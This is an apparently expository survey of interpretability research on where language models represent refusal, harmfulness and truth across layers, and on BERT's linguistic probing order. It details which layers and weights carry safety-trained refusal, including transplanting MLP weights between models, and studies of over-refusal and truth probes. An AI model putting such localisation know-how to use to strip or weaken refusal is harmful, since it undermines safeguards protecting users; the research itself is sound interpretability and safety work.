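Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Arditi and colleagues made these two differences overlap nearly completely in their validation set by dropping harmful requests that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse. A scan scored on such data could find the layer that best represents harmfulness, and the researcher would report it as the layer for refusal.

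Jiachen Zhao, Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by token position. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports their result as a direction that represents harmfulness, measured at the last token of the request, and another that represents refusal, measured at the formatting tokens after it. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it doesn't refuse it.

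Chua and colleagues compared the refusal and harmfulness directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues also chose layer 12 for refusal in the closely related Llama-3 8B. If the two models behave alike, refusal is especially hard to distinguish from harmfulness at the layer they chose.

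Both directions come from the same requests but different token positions, so they might differ only because the tokens do. Chua and colleagues therefore used different comparisons to measure two more directions while the model was writing its answer. For refusal, they compared refusing answers with harmful ones, and for harmfulness, they compared harmful answers with benign ones. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were similar, and so were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles. Token position alone wouldn't produce this pattern. At layer 12, all four directions largely coincided.

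Chua and colleagues then looked for the layers with the clearest separation, as part of a method for making refusal more robust. They used layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The 80% limit in the 2024 search would have excluded most of these layers.

How distinct harmfulness and refusal appear depends on where a researcher measures them. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions for the two concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the last token of the request but 0.49 within the written reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson considers the first figure nearly tautological because the groups of requests used to compute the two directions overlap.

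### When wording does the work

A probe can also separate harmful from harmless requests for reasons that have little to do with either concept. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts in three models and found high accuracy across many layers. The malicious prompts came from WildJailbreak, a dataset of attacks on chat models, and the benign ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, so a probe could do well just by telling the two datasets apart.

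The researchers then tested the same probes on 100 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, an error known as over-refusal. The probes classified most of these prompts as malicious. A probe that detected harm itself should have classified them as benign. These probes may have learned to detect alarming words or the model's tendency to refuse, and the experiment can't show which.

Maskey and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell wrongly refused safe requests from rightly refused harmful ones. Accuracy was already perfect at layer 1, but they warn that the two groups came from different datasets and used different words, which may have been enough for the probe to separate them. Another of their probes identified which of five tasks a prompt contained with 80% accuracy at the first layer, because each task had its own standard wording.

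In the comparison between harmless requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, accuracy rose more gradually and peaked in the middle layers. This comparison is more informative about refusal because the two groups don't differ in harmfulness. A text-only classifier, or requests matched in wording like those in Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiments, would show how much of an early peak comes from vocabulary.

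### Where safety training changed the weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which weights carry refusal from one model to another. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model that lacked the same safety training, then counted how many harmful requests the combined model refused. The two pairs were RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers), and saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). They used three sets of 30 harmful prompts for each pair, keeping only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

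Copying all the MLP weights transferred much more refusal than copying all the attention weights. In the first pair, the combined model refused 19, 17 and 27 prompts with the copied MLP weights, compared with 5, 2 and 10 with the copied attention weights. In the second pair, the counts were 21, 4 and 17 compared with 5, 0 and 0. On a new set of 100 prompts, the first pair's counts were 61 and 8.

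This result is large and consistent, but the MLPs have about four times as many weights as the attention parts in the Llama pair and about seven times as many in the Qwen-based pair. The MLPs also carried over a good deal of over-refusal. In the larger test of the first pair, the combined model refused 33 of 100 benign prompts chosen to test for this error.

Attention also matters for refusal. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that MLPs supplied only 38% of the refusal signal written at the last token before the answer. The attention contribution was spread across many heads, and it took 67 of them to account for 80% of the specific effect. MLP weights may hold most of what safety training changed, and attention may carry the result to the token where the model begins its answer.

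The evidence on depth is much weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and searched for the best set of blocks to copy. They ran six searches, using three sets of prompts for each of two pairs of models, and the block containing layers 8 to 11 came first every time. In four searches, it led the next block by a single prompt. In the other two, it tied with other blocks and won on a secondary count of safe answers that weren't explicit refusals. Six wins out of six are unlikely to be pure luck, but the searches aren't independent and involved only two pairs of models.

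In the test with 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 produced 11. Because these counts differ by only two, z in McNemar's test can't exceed 2/√2, or 1.41, no matter how many prompts were refused in both cases. The data therefore don't rule out the later block as the best one.

Larger transplants don't clearly point to the middle layers either. In the first pair, copying all the weights in the first half of the network led to 24 refusals out of 100, and copying the second half led to 44, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half did better on two sets of prompts and tied on the third. Copying five middle layers of the first pair produced eight refusals, the same number as copying the first five or the last five.

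Single blocks may be the wrong unit because their effects depend on one another. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 and 16 to 19 together produced 29 refusals, although layers 16 to 19 alone produced no more than seven. Copying six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, and copying all seven produced 61.

Zong and colleagues connect their work to "safety layers", an idea they credit to Wei Zhao and colleagues (2024), who identified such layers by pruning. Pruning, like noising, tests which layers a model needs in order to refuse, while a transplant, like denoising, tests which layers are enough to make another model refuse. The two methods can therefore identify different layers.

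### A middle region in the 8B Llama models

Several of these studies used Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, so their results can be compared on closely related networks.

| Study | What the layer represents | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Greatest influence on refusal, after filters | 12 |
| Maskey and colleagues | Largest gap between refused and answered requests | 11 and 17 |
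| Reblitz-Richardson | Refusal already settled | 16 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Greatest influence, end of prompt | 15 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Greatest influence, written reasoning | 23 |
| Chua and colleagues | Clearest separation from harmfulness | 25–28 |
| Zong and colleagues | MLP weights that best transfer refusal | 8–11 |

The first four rows of the table concern refusal at the end of the prompt, and they fall between layers 11 and 17, or relative depths of 0.34 to 0.53. Since the researchers used different rules and different versions of the model, their agreement is reasonable support for a broad middle region. The late layers in the table come from other tokens or from a search for something other than the strongest refusal signal.

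None of these findings establishes that refusal is located in a single layer. Zong and colleagues make the most specific claim, suggesting that layer 8 stands out within its block in the Qwen-based pair. Layer 8 had the most refusals of the four layers on each set of 30 prompts, but only by one prompt each time (3 to 2, 5 to 4 and 6 to 5).

In much larger models, the chosen layer may not even be in the middle region. Arditi and colleagues chose layers 26% and 31% of the way through the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and 78% of the way through Qwen 72B.

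## Truthfulness and the kind of statement tested

The layer that researchers report for refusal depends heavily on their rule for choosing it. The layer they report for truthfulness also depends on which statements they test. In the same model, probes can detect truth from layer 4 for simple facts but only in the late layers for sums, and a probe that is nearly always right about plain statements can misjudge nearly all negated ones.

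Most of this research looks for a truth direction, a direction in the residual stream along which the activations of true and false statements separate. Researchers usually read it at a statement's last token, because attention can gather information from the whole statement there.

### How the early studies chose a layer

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify 6,084 statements on six topics as true or false, testing it each time on a topic left out of training. In each of two 32-layer models, they tried only layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last. Accuracy was highest at layer 20 in OPT-6.7B (71%) and at layer 16 in Llama-2-7B (83%). Layer 16 was the earliest they tried, so accuracy in Llama-2-7B may peak even earlier.

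The best layer in OPT moved to 28 when the same kind of classifier was tested on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. The paper doesn't explain the move. Layer 28 was less than two percentage points more accurate than the last layer, a difference of about four sentences. The paper calls the differences significant, but the significance test seems to compare 14 trainings of each classifier. If so, it accounts for variation from the random starting weights but not from the choice of sentences.

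In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used activation patching to choose a layer. They asked Llama-2-13B whether the claim that Chicago is in Canada was true, patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto", and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Patching at the end of the statement had a strong effect across a run of layers. They chose the last of these layers, layer 15 of 40, and read its activations at the full stop. Patching tests which activations affect the model's output, so layer 15 is not necessarily the layer where truth is easiest to read.

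They add that their results hardly change across the middle layers, but that applies to their plots of one dataset at a time. They switched to layer 12 to compare statements with their negations, and that comparison depends strongly on the layer.

A third rule compares variances. According to Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used it to choose layer 12. The score for layer l is

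R(l) = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (V_true + V_false)

Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of true and false statements, μ is the average over all the statements, and V_true and V_false are the variances within the two classes. Each term is an average over the dimensions of the residual stream.

Like Cohen's d, the ratio compares the distance between the classes with the spread inside them, but it counts spread in every direction, including directions unrelated to truth. A layer can therefore have a low ratio even if a probe separates the classes easily. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance for simple facts and 1% for one-step sums, although probes did well on both.

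### Nine tasks, with a probe at every layer

Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma. They used nine tasks, six about the locations of cities and three about arithmetic, and tested each probe on 300 to 600 statements. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

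| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, plain or negated | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers, nearly perfect |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers, nearly perfect |
| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers, nearly perfect |
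| Counting over five or six cities | The same, with a longer list | Late layers, AUROC about 0.8 for five cities |
| Arithmetic with one to three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, and weaker with each added operation |

Counting over two cities belongs with the simple facts because the model can just check whether both cities are in the country. This shortcut doesn't work with three cities, and AUROC fell almost as far as it did with five. At layer 12, AUROC was only about 0.65 for one-step sums, while for simple facts it had been close to 1 since much earlier layers. The variance ratio also peaked at different layers for different tasks.

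The layer where a probe works best on sums is thus weak evidence of where to look for facts. Even when probes work on two tasks at the same layer, they may use a different direction for each. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of five cities had an AUROC of 0.82 on new five-city lists, but one trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on them.

The late, weak results on hard tasks have two other possible explanations. Poulis and colleagues point out that the harder statements are also longer. They also did not check whether the models could do the tasks. The false sums were off by at most ten, and if a model cannot compute (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) internally, it has no information about whether the stated answer is correct for a probe to detect. The late start for one-step sums is better evidence of a real difference in depth, because probes could read the truth of those sums in later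 layers.

### Why negation reverses the answer

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" is nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, the same probe has an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the probe works on both kinds of statement.

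An AUROC of 0 requires as much information as an AUROC of 1, so the early layers clearly represent something related to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it may be how closely terms are associated. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a detector of such associations would be right about affirmative statements and wrong about negated ones. The probability that a model assigns to a text behaves similarly. In Llama-2-70B, it correlated with truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

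Bürger and colleagues describe the conflict with two directions. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, give the equation as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points the same way for both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, reverses when the statement contains "not".

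The inverted answers follow from this equation. Truth moves the activation along t_G + t_P in affirmative statements and along t_G − t_P in negated ones. A probe that has learned t_G + t_P therefore gives a negated statement the score

τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

A probe trained on only affirmative or only negated statements gives the other kind scores with the wrong sign if t_P is longer than t_G. It does no better than chance if they are equally long, and it is right if t_G is longer. Training on both kinds cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes generalised better after training on statements together with their negations.

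Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should give inverted answers at that layer, and it did. At layer 12, both explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more and the share of t_P was falling. They concluded that Bürger and colleagues, who studied only layer 12, had found a transitional stage rather than a general property of how models represent truth.

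Results from a second model, Llama-2-13B, support this reading. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false affirmative statements was opposite to the direction for negated statements in early layers, at right angles to it around layer 12, and the same later. The equation predicts this sequence if t_G starts shorter than t_P and gradually becomes longer, with the right angle occurring where their lengths are equal.

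The exact layer is less certain. Poulis and colleagues report the shares for only one model, and at layer 12 about a third of the truth-related variance lies outside both directions. The two directions may still describe layer 12 well, but a researcher who studied layer 7 would have found mostly t_P, and one who studied layer 20 would probably have found mostly t_G.

### Asking the model for a verdict

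The prompt also changes what a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions from the two versions were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements were less accurate when tested on the version with the question, and the loss was sharp at particular layers for plain and negated facts. With the question, truth became readable at a later layer for some tasks, most clearly for counting over two cities, and peak probe accuracy was sometimes lower.

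Including a question in the prompt helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to simple facts when the statements appeared on their own, but its average AUROC on them was 0.96 when the prompt included a question.

In control prompts, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence also shifted the directions, but by less. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer" produced directions that again resembled those for bare statements, so the question alone was not enough to cause the effect. After "Answer:", the model's next token is its judgment of the statement, so the probe may be detecting that upcoming judgment as well as the statement's truth.

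### One model under several criteria

Three of these studies scanned Llama-3.1-8B, but not always the same version. The base model was only pretrained, while the Instruct version was also post-trained.

| Study | Version | Statements | What the layer marks | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Base | Six topics, including negated and compound statements | Highest variance ratio | 12 |
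| Bao and colleagues | Instruct | The same | Highest variance ratio | 13 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Instruct | Affirmative facts | Probe nearly perfect | From 4 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Instruct | Affirmative and negated facts | t_G and t_P explain equal shares | 12 |
| Long and colleagues | Instruct | Affirmative and negated templates | Highest probe accuracy | About 14 |
| Long and colleagues | Instruct | Statements with "and" or "or", and open-domain claims | Highest probe accuracy | 16 |

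The first two rows come from *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which counts layers from 0. Long and colleagues count from 1, so layer 13 of the Instruct model in the first study is probably layer 14 in the second, and the variance ratio and probe accuracy agree more closely on templates than they appear to from the layer numbers.

The move from layer 14 to layer 16 is harder to interpret. Long and colleagues suggest that processing "and" and "or" requires the extra depth. But they trained their probes to predict the model's answer, "True" or "False", not whether the statement was true. The difference is small for affirmative statements, because with a neutral prompt the model answered 97% of them correctly, but it answered only 53% of statements with "or" correctly. A peak on "or" statements therefore shows where the model's answer is most readable, even though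 that answer is often wrong.

The published accuracies also appear to rise until about layer 14 or 15 and then level off, rather than peak at layer 16. Across three prompts and two kinds of probe, the highest score fell at layer 15, 16, 17 or 21, depending on the combination. With a neutral prompt, the probe based on t_G reached 85.6% at layer 16 and 85.4% at layer 17, and it stayed above 82% through the last layer. Logistic regression varied between about 72% and 76% from layer 14 onward, with a reported spread of 3.5 to 6.4 points at each layer.

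Their choice of layer for the second model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, has a similar problem. They name layer 21, but the probe based on t_G scored highest at layer 24 or 26, depending on the prompt. Their table also ends at layer 32, though the model has 42 layers.

### Weak models or surface features

Researchers disagree about why truth probes fail on negation. Bao and colleagues hold that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. Others argue that the probes pick up surface features that happen to correlate with truth in the training data.

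Bao and colleagues first used the variance ratio to choose a layer for each model. It was layer 12 in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 13 in Llama-2-13B and 33 in Llama-3.1-70B. For the post-trained versions, it was the same layer or the next one. All these layers are at relative depths between 0.33 and 0.41. But in Llama-2-7B, only one of the six topics, Spanish words and their translations, had a clear peak, so the choice of layer 12 is poorly supported for that model.

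They then trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations.

| Model | Topics on which probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and Instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the stronger models, all four kinds of probe performed about equally well, so Bao and colleagues infer that the failures come from the models rather than the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a topic could pass with a probe barely better than guessing.

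They also tested each model at only one layer, and the choice of layer matters. According to the equation for t_G and t_P, small differences between topics near the transition decide which of the two is longer, so a probe should succeed on some topics and fail on others there. Llama-3.1-8B gave this mixed result at layers 12 and 13, as did Llama-2-13B at layer 13, close to where the two kinds of statement had separated at right angles in the earlier study. The same probes might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later.

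The flat curves for Llama-2-7B may have a similar explanation. Each curve pools affirmative, negated and compound statements. In this mixture, the effects of t_P on the two class averages largely cancel, while t_P adds to the spread within each class. A model could therefore separate true from false affirmative statements well and still have a low ratio. Azaria and Mitchell reached 83% accuracy with Llama-2-7B on statements that were mostly affirmative, so the model does carry some of this signal.

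Model strength probably matters too. Marks and Tegmark compared "x is larger than y" statements with "x is smaller than y" statements. The direction separating true from false statements was opposite for the two forms in Llama-2-13B but the same in Llama-2-70B, and probes generalised better in the larger models. The two views are compatible, because early layers carry a surface signal even in a capable model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and stronger models seem more likely to have replaced it with a general signal by the layer that researchers test. To separate the effects of depth and strength, researchers would have to run the negation test at every layer of both weak and strong models.

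Bao and colleagues also tested whether their probes could find a truth direction in an untrained network. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the four kinds of probe at layer 12 on statements about animals. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for every probe with the trained weights. If the dataset had the 164 statements that Long and colleagues list for this topic, the test set had about 49. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would then be about 0.08, so even 0.58 would be consistent with guessing.

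The gap is large enough to show that the signal comes from training. It doesn't show that the signal is truth, because training also teaches a model which animals and classes go together. The check covered only one layer and one topic, so it isn't evidence for layer 12 over any other layer.

### Using the layer on other statements

A probe's accuracy can fall almost to chance on new material. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human errors. In Llama-2-7B-chat, its accuracy was 82% on new questions from the same set and 54% on average across eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets instead raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task to about 70%. The improvement came from the variety of datasets rather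 than the amount of data from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

For each training dataset, Liu and colleagues found the one or two most accurate of the model's 1,024 attention heads, whatever their layer, and trained a final probe on all the selected heads together. Their result gives some support to the idea of a shared truth signal, but no reason to place that signal in one layer.

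Other studies still choose one layer and then reuse it. *LUMOS (2026)* scans the layers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on separate development data, which avoids the winner's curse but fits the layer to that kind of data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle (2025)* chooses the best of six layers on the original statements and keeps it for altered versions. This is a fair test of an existing monitor, but a fall in accuracy could mean either that the model's representation of truth is fragile or that another layer would suit the altered statements better.

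If probe accuracy peaks at one layer on one dataset, it is reasonable to use that layer for statements of the same kind, with the same prompt and the same model. Calling it the place where the model represents truth requires more evidence. A researcher should at least train probes on affirmative statements and test them on negated ones at every layer, repeat the scan on a task that requires calculation, and report the peak for each kind of statement separately.

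## Syntax and the order of linguistic levels

Claims about facts, refusal and truth each place a single concept in particular layers, while an older group of claims concerns the order in which levels of language appear across layers. In 2019, researchers reported that the language model BERT follows the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline, with parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then meaning. Later studies support a loose version of this order, in which surface properties of words come before syntax. The finer ranking of tasks depends on the test sentences and the measure, and the peak layers of individual tasks have been even less stable.

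### The 2019 claims

BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied its 12-layer version, BERT-base, and its 24-layer version, BERT-large, with a method called edge probing. A classifier labels one or two stretches of text using only BERT's vectors for them. For example, it might receive the vectors for "the nurse" and "she" and predict whether they refer to the same person. The classifier doesn't receive the rest of the sentence, so it has to rely on the context BERT has already added to those vectors.

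Across eight such tasks, they found that information about parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents (the phrases of a sentence), dependencies (which word depends on which), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The syntactic tasks tended to depend on a few layers, while information for the semantic tasks was generally spread across the whole network.

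"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" describes its work as exploratory and the order as an average from which individual sentences can depart. In a sentence saying that a player "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. A few layers later, after they had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. The semantic role helped to settle the entity type, a supposedly simpler question.

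Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole syntax trees. In "The old dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked" and "old" depends on "dog", so "old" is two links from "barked" and has a depth of two. Their structural probe learns one matrix, B, for distances and another, C, for depths:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

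‖Chᵢ‖² ≈ depth of word i

Here hᵢ is the vector for word i. Such matrices existed for BERT but not for the baselines. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports that the probe recovered tree depth best from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and layers 14 to 19 of BERT-large, so even in the original work the best location was a range of layers.

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) described three zones, with surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The evidence is weakest for the semantic zone. *A Primer in BERTology* points out that only one of the paper's semantic tasks scored highest at the last layer, while performance on three others peaked near the middle and then fell considerably. The survey also cites another 2019 study in which part-of-speech tagging worked best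 in the middle layers, which conflicts with its place at the start of the pipeline.

### Two ways to average over layers

Tenney and colleagues summarised each task by an average layer instead of a peak, and they calculated this average in two ways. For the first, they gave the probe a weighted sum of all the layers:

h = γ Σ s(l) h(l)

The probe learns the weights s(l), which are positive and add up to 1, along with an overall scale γ. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

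centre of gravity = Σ l × s(l)

In BERT-large, l runs from 0 (the input vectors) to 24. If the probe gave every layer the same weight, the centre of gravity would be 12, so a value near 12 can mean either that layer 12 matters most or that no layer stands out. The weights for two of the semantic tasks were close to uniform, so their centres of gravity carry little information about location.

The second average uses a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain from layer l is the improvement in score when the probe can also see that layer, and the expected layer weights each layer number by its gain:

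Δ(l) = score(l) − score(l−1)

expected layer = Σ l × Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Both sums start at layer 1. They exclude items that a probe can already label from the input vectors and items that it gets wrong even with all the layers.

An average can hide where the gains occur. The table shows invented gains, in percentage points, for three tasks in an eight-layer model.

| Task | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Expected layer |
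|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | **12** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | **12** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | **18** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Tasks A and B both gain most at layer 2, but their expected layers, which are averages, are 2 and 4. Layer 4 adds nothing to task B. The expected layers also place task C before task B, although the model makes two thirds of its progress on B before it makes any on C.

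The expected layer is also sensitive to small losses near the output. Gains can be negative, and Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop in the last one or two layers, which they attribute to overfitting. Suppose a task in a 24-layer model has a total gain of 10 points and an expected layer of 5, so that the sum of gains weighted by layer number is 50. If noise lowers the probe's score by half a point at the last layer, the weighted sum falls by 24 × 0.5 = 12, to 38, and the total gain falls to 9.5. The expected layer then drops from 5 to 38/9.5 = 4.0.

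The two measures put the tasks in broadly the same order but at very different depths. In BERT-large, the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow shortcuts that work on easy examples. Their results therefore support the order of the tasks better than the location of any one task.

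### How far apart the words are

If a model resolves easy cases in early layers, the expected layer depends on how many easy cases a dataset contains. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the earlier measurements for BERT-base but questioned their interpretation. They grouped the test items by context length, the distance between the first and last words that a prediction involves. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations between nouns, the expected layer rose as they included items with longer contexts.

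Datasets differ in their mix of lengths, and this can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared items of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range. But in their deliberately extreme example, with only long dependencies (nine words or more) and only short entities (three to five), dependencies would appear to come later.

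To compare two tasks fairly, they gave both the same mix of lengths:

difference = Σ P₁(c) × [E₂(c) − E₁(c)]

Here E₁(c) and E₂(c) are the two tasks' expected layers for items of length c, and P₁(c) is the share of such items in the first task's data. For one pair of tasks, this changed the difference by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times as large because the original difference was close to zero. For another pair, the difference shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers. In a 12-layer model, shifts of this size can change the order of tasks that are close together.

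Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths separately for each task. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so length can't produce every order. The 196 also include rankings that depend on combinations of datasets nobody would collect. Still, a paper that ranks tasks by average layer should show the results for each range of lengths, as Slobodkin and colleagues recommend.

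Niu and colleagues (2022) questioned the pipeline account more broadly, doubting that layer depth is the right explanation for what probes find in BERT. They used a probe called GridLoc, which takes into account token position, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. A scan that varies only the layer holds these other factors fixed or averages over them, so it can't show whether they matter more than depth.

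### Where accuracy peaks and where it rises

A probe can perform a task best from the middle layers of a network even if most of the useful information appears near the start. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured both locations in seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. They used two pairs of tasks in which one task should need more context than the other. In the first pair, the probe predicted a word's part of speech, with one task for words that had their most frequent tag and another for words that had a rarer one. In the second pair, one task was to find the word that a given word depends on (its parent), and the other was to find the parent of that parent (its grandparent).

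| Task | Highest accuracy: average layer (range) | Largest gain: average layer (range) | Share of gains in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 (2–6) | 2.3 (1–4) | 76% |
| Rarer tag | 6.1 (4–11) | 1.3 (1–2) | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 (5–9) | 2.1 (1–4) | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 (5–9) | 2.1 (1–3) | 61% |

The third column compares a probe's accuracy at each layer with its accuracy at the previous layer. For the last column, the probe takes both layers as input, so information lost in the later layer doesn't lower that layer's score.

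Accuracy on rarer tags peaked later than accuracy on the most frequent tags in all seven models, as the pipeline account would predict. But the largest gain in accuracy came earlier for rarer tags than for frequent ones in five models, and at the same layer in the other two. A researcher could therefore report either order from the same probes. A large early gain makes sense because rarer tags depend on context, which the model first adds in its first layer. Accuracy then improves slowly over later layers until it peaks.

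The evidence for parents and grandparents is mixed under both measures. Accuracy on grandparents peaked later than accuracy on parents in three models, at the same layer in three, and earlier in one. The first three layers contributed a smaller share of the gains for grandparents than for parents in five of the seven models, all except Czech and Hebrew.

The early layers may matter even more than their shares suggest. Kunz and Kuhlmann set negative gains to zero, so random fluctuations in the nine later layers can only increase those layers' share.

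The individual peaks varied much more than the averages. For rarer tags, accuracy was highest at layer 4 in the Finnish model and layer 11 in the German one, so a peak found in one 12-layer BERT can be seven layers away in another. This doesn't show that Finnish and German need different depths, because the models also differed in training data and, in some cases, training details.

### Memorisation, control tasks and selectivity

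A probe for grammar can also score well by memorizing words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked 17 edge probing datasets for test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, since a classifier could label these correctly from memory. Memorization would work for 98% of the part-of-speech items in OntoNotes, a widely used dataset. The figures for other tasks were 71% for named entities, 45% for constituents, 32% for semantic roles and 3% for relations between nouns.

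The tasks become harder to memorise in roughly the order of the pipeline, which suggests another reason why parts of speech seem to come first. The expected layer partly corrects for this by excluding what a probe can do with the input vectors alone. But Tenney and colleagues report that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, so the expected layer for that task depends mainly on the remaining 11%.

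Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the memorisable items and compared trained encoders with random-weight versions of the same networks. On semantic roles, the accuracy of a small nonlinear probe fell by 5% with the trained BERT and by 15% with the random one. The random encoders lost more accuracy on 11 of the 17 datasets, and four of the other six had few memorisable items to remove. This is good evidence that training adds grammatical information and that biased test sets had hidden some of the difference. They probed only the top layer, so the results are not evidence about the order of layers.

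In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure memorisation directly. Each word is given a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe has to memorise the labels to predict them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a large probe scores 97% on real tags and 85% on random ones, its selectivity is 12 points. If a simpler probe scores 95% and 60%, its selectivity is 35 points, and its result is easier to attribute to the model despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that simpler probes were generally more selective.

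The shuffling test described earlier can't replace a control task. It shuffles labels among individual items, so "dog" may be labelled an adverb in one sentence and a verb in the next, and memorising the word no longer helps. A probe that only memorises words will therefore easily score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer appears to be the peak. Suppose a probe's accuracy on the real task is 95% at all 12 layers, but its accuracy on the control task falls from 80% at layer 1 to 50% at layer 12 because the identity of each word becomes harder to read. Selectivity then rises from 15 to 45 points and peaks at the last layer, although the property is equally readable at every layer. A paper that reports a selectivity peak should also show both accuracy curves.

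### Words and word forms in newer models

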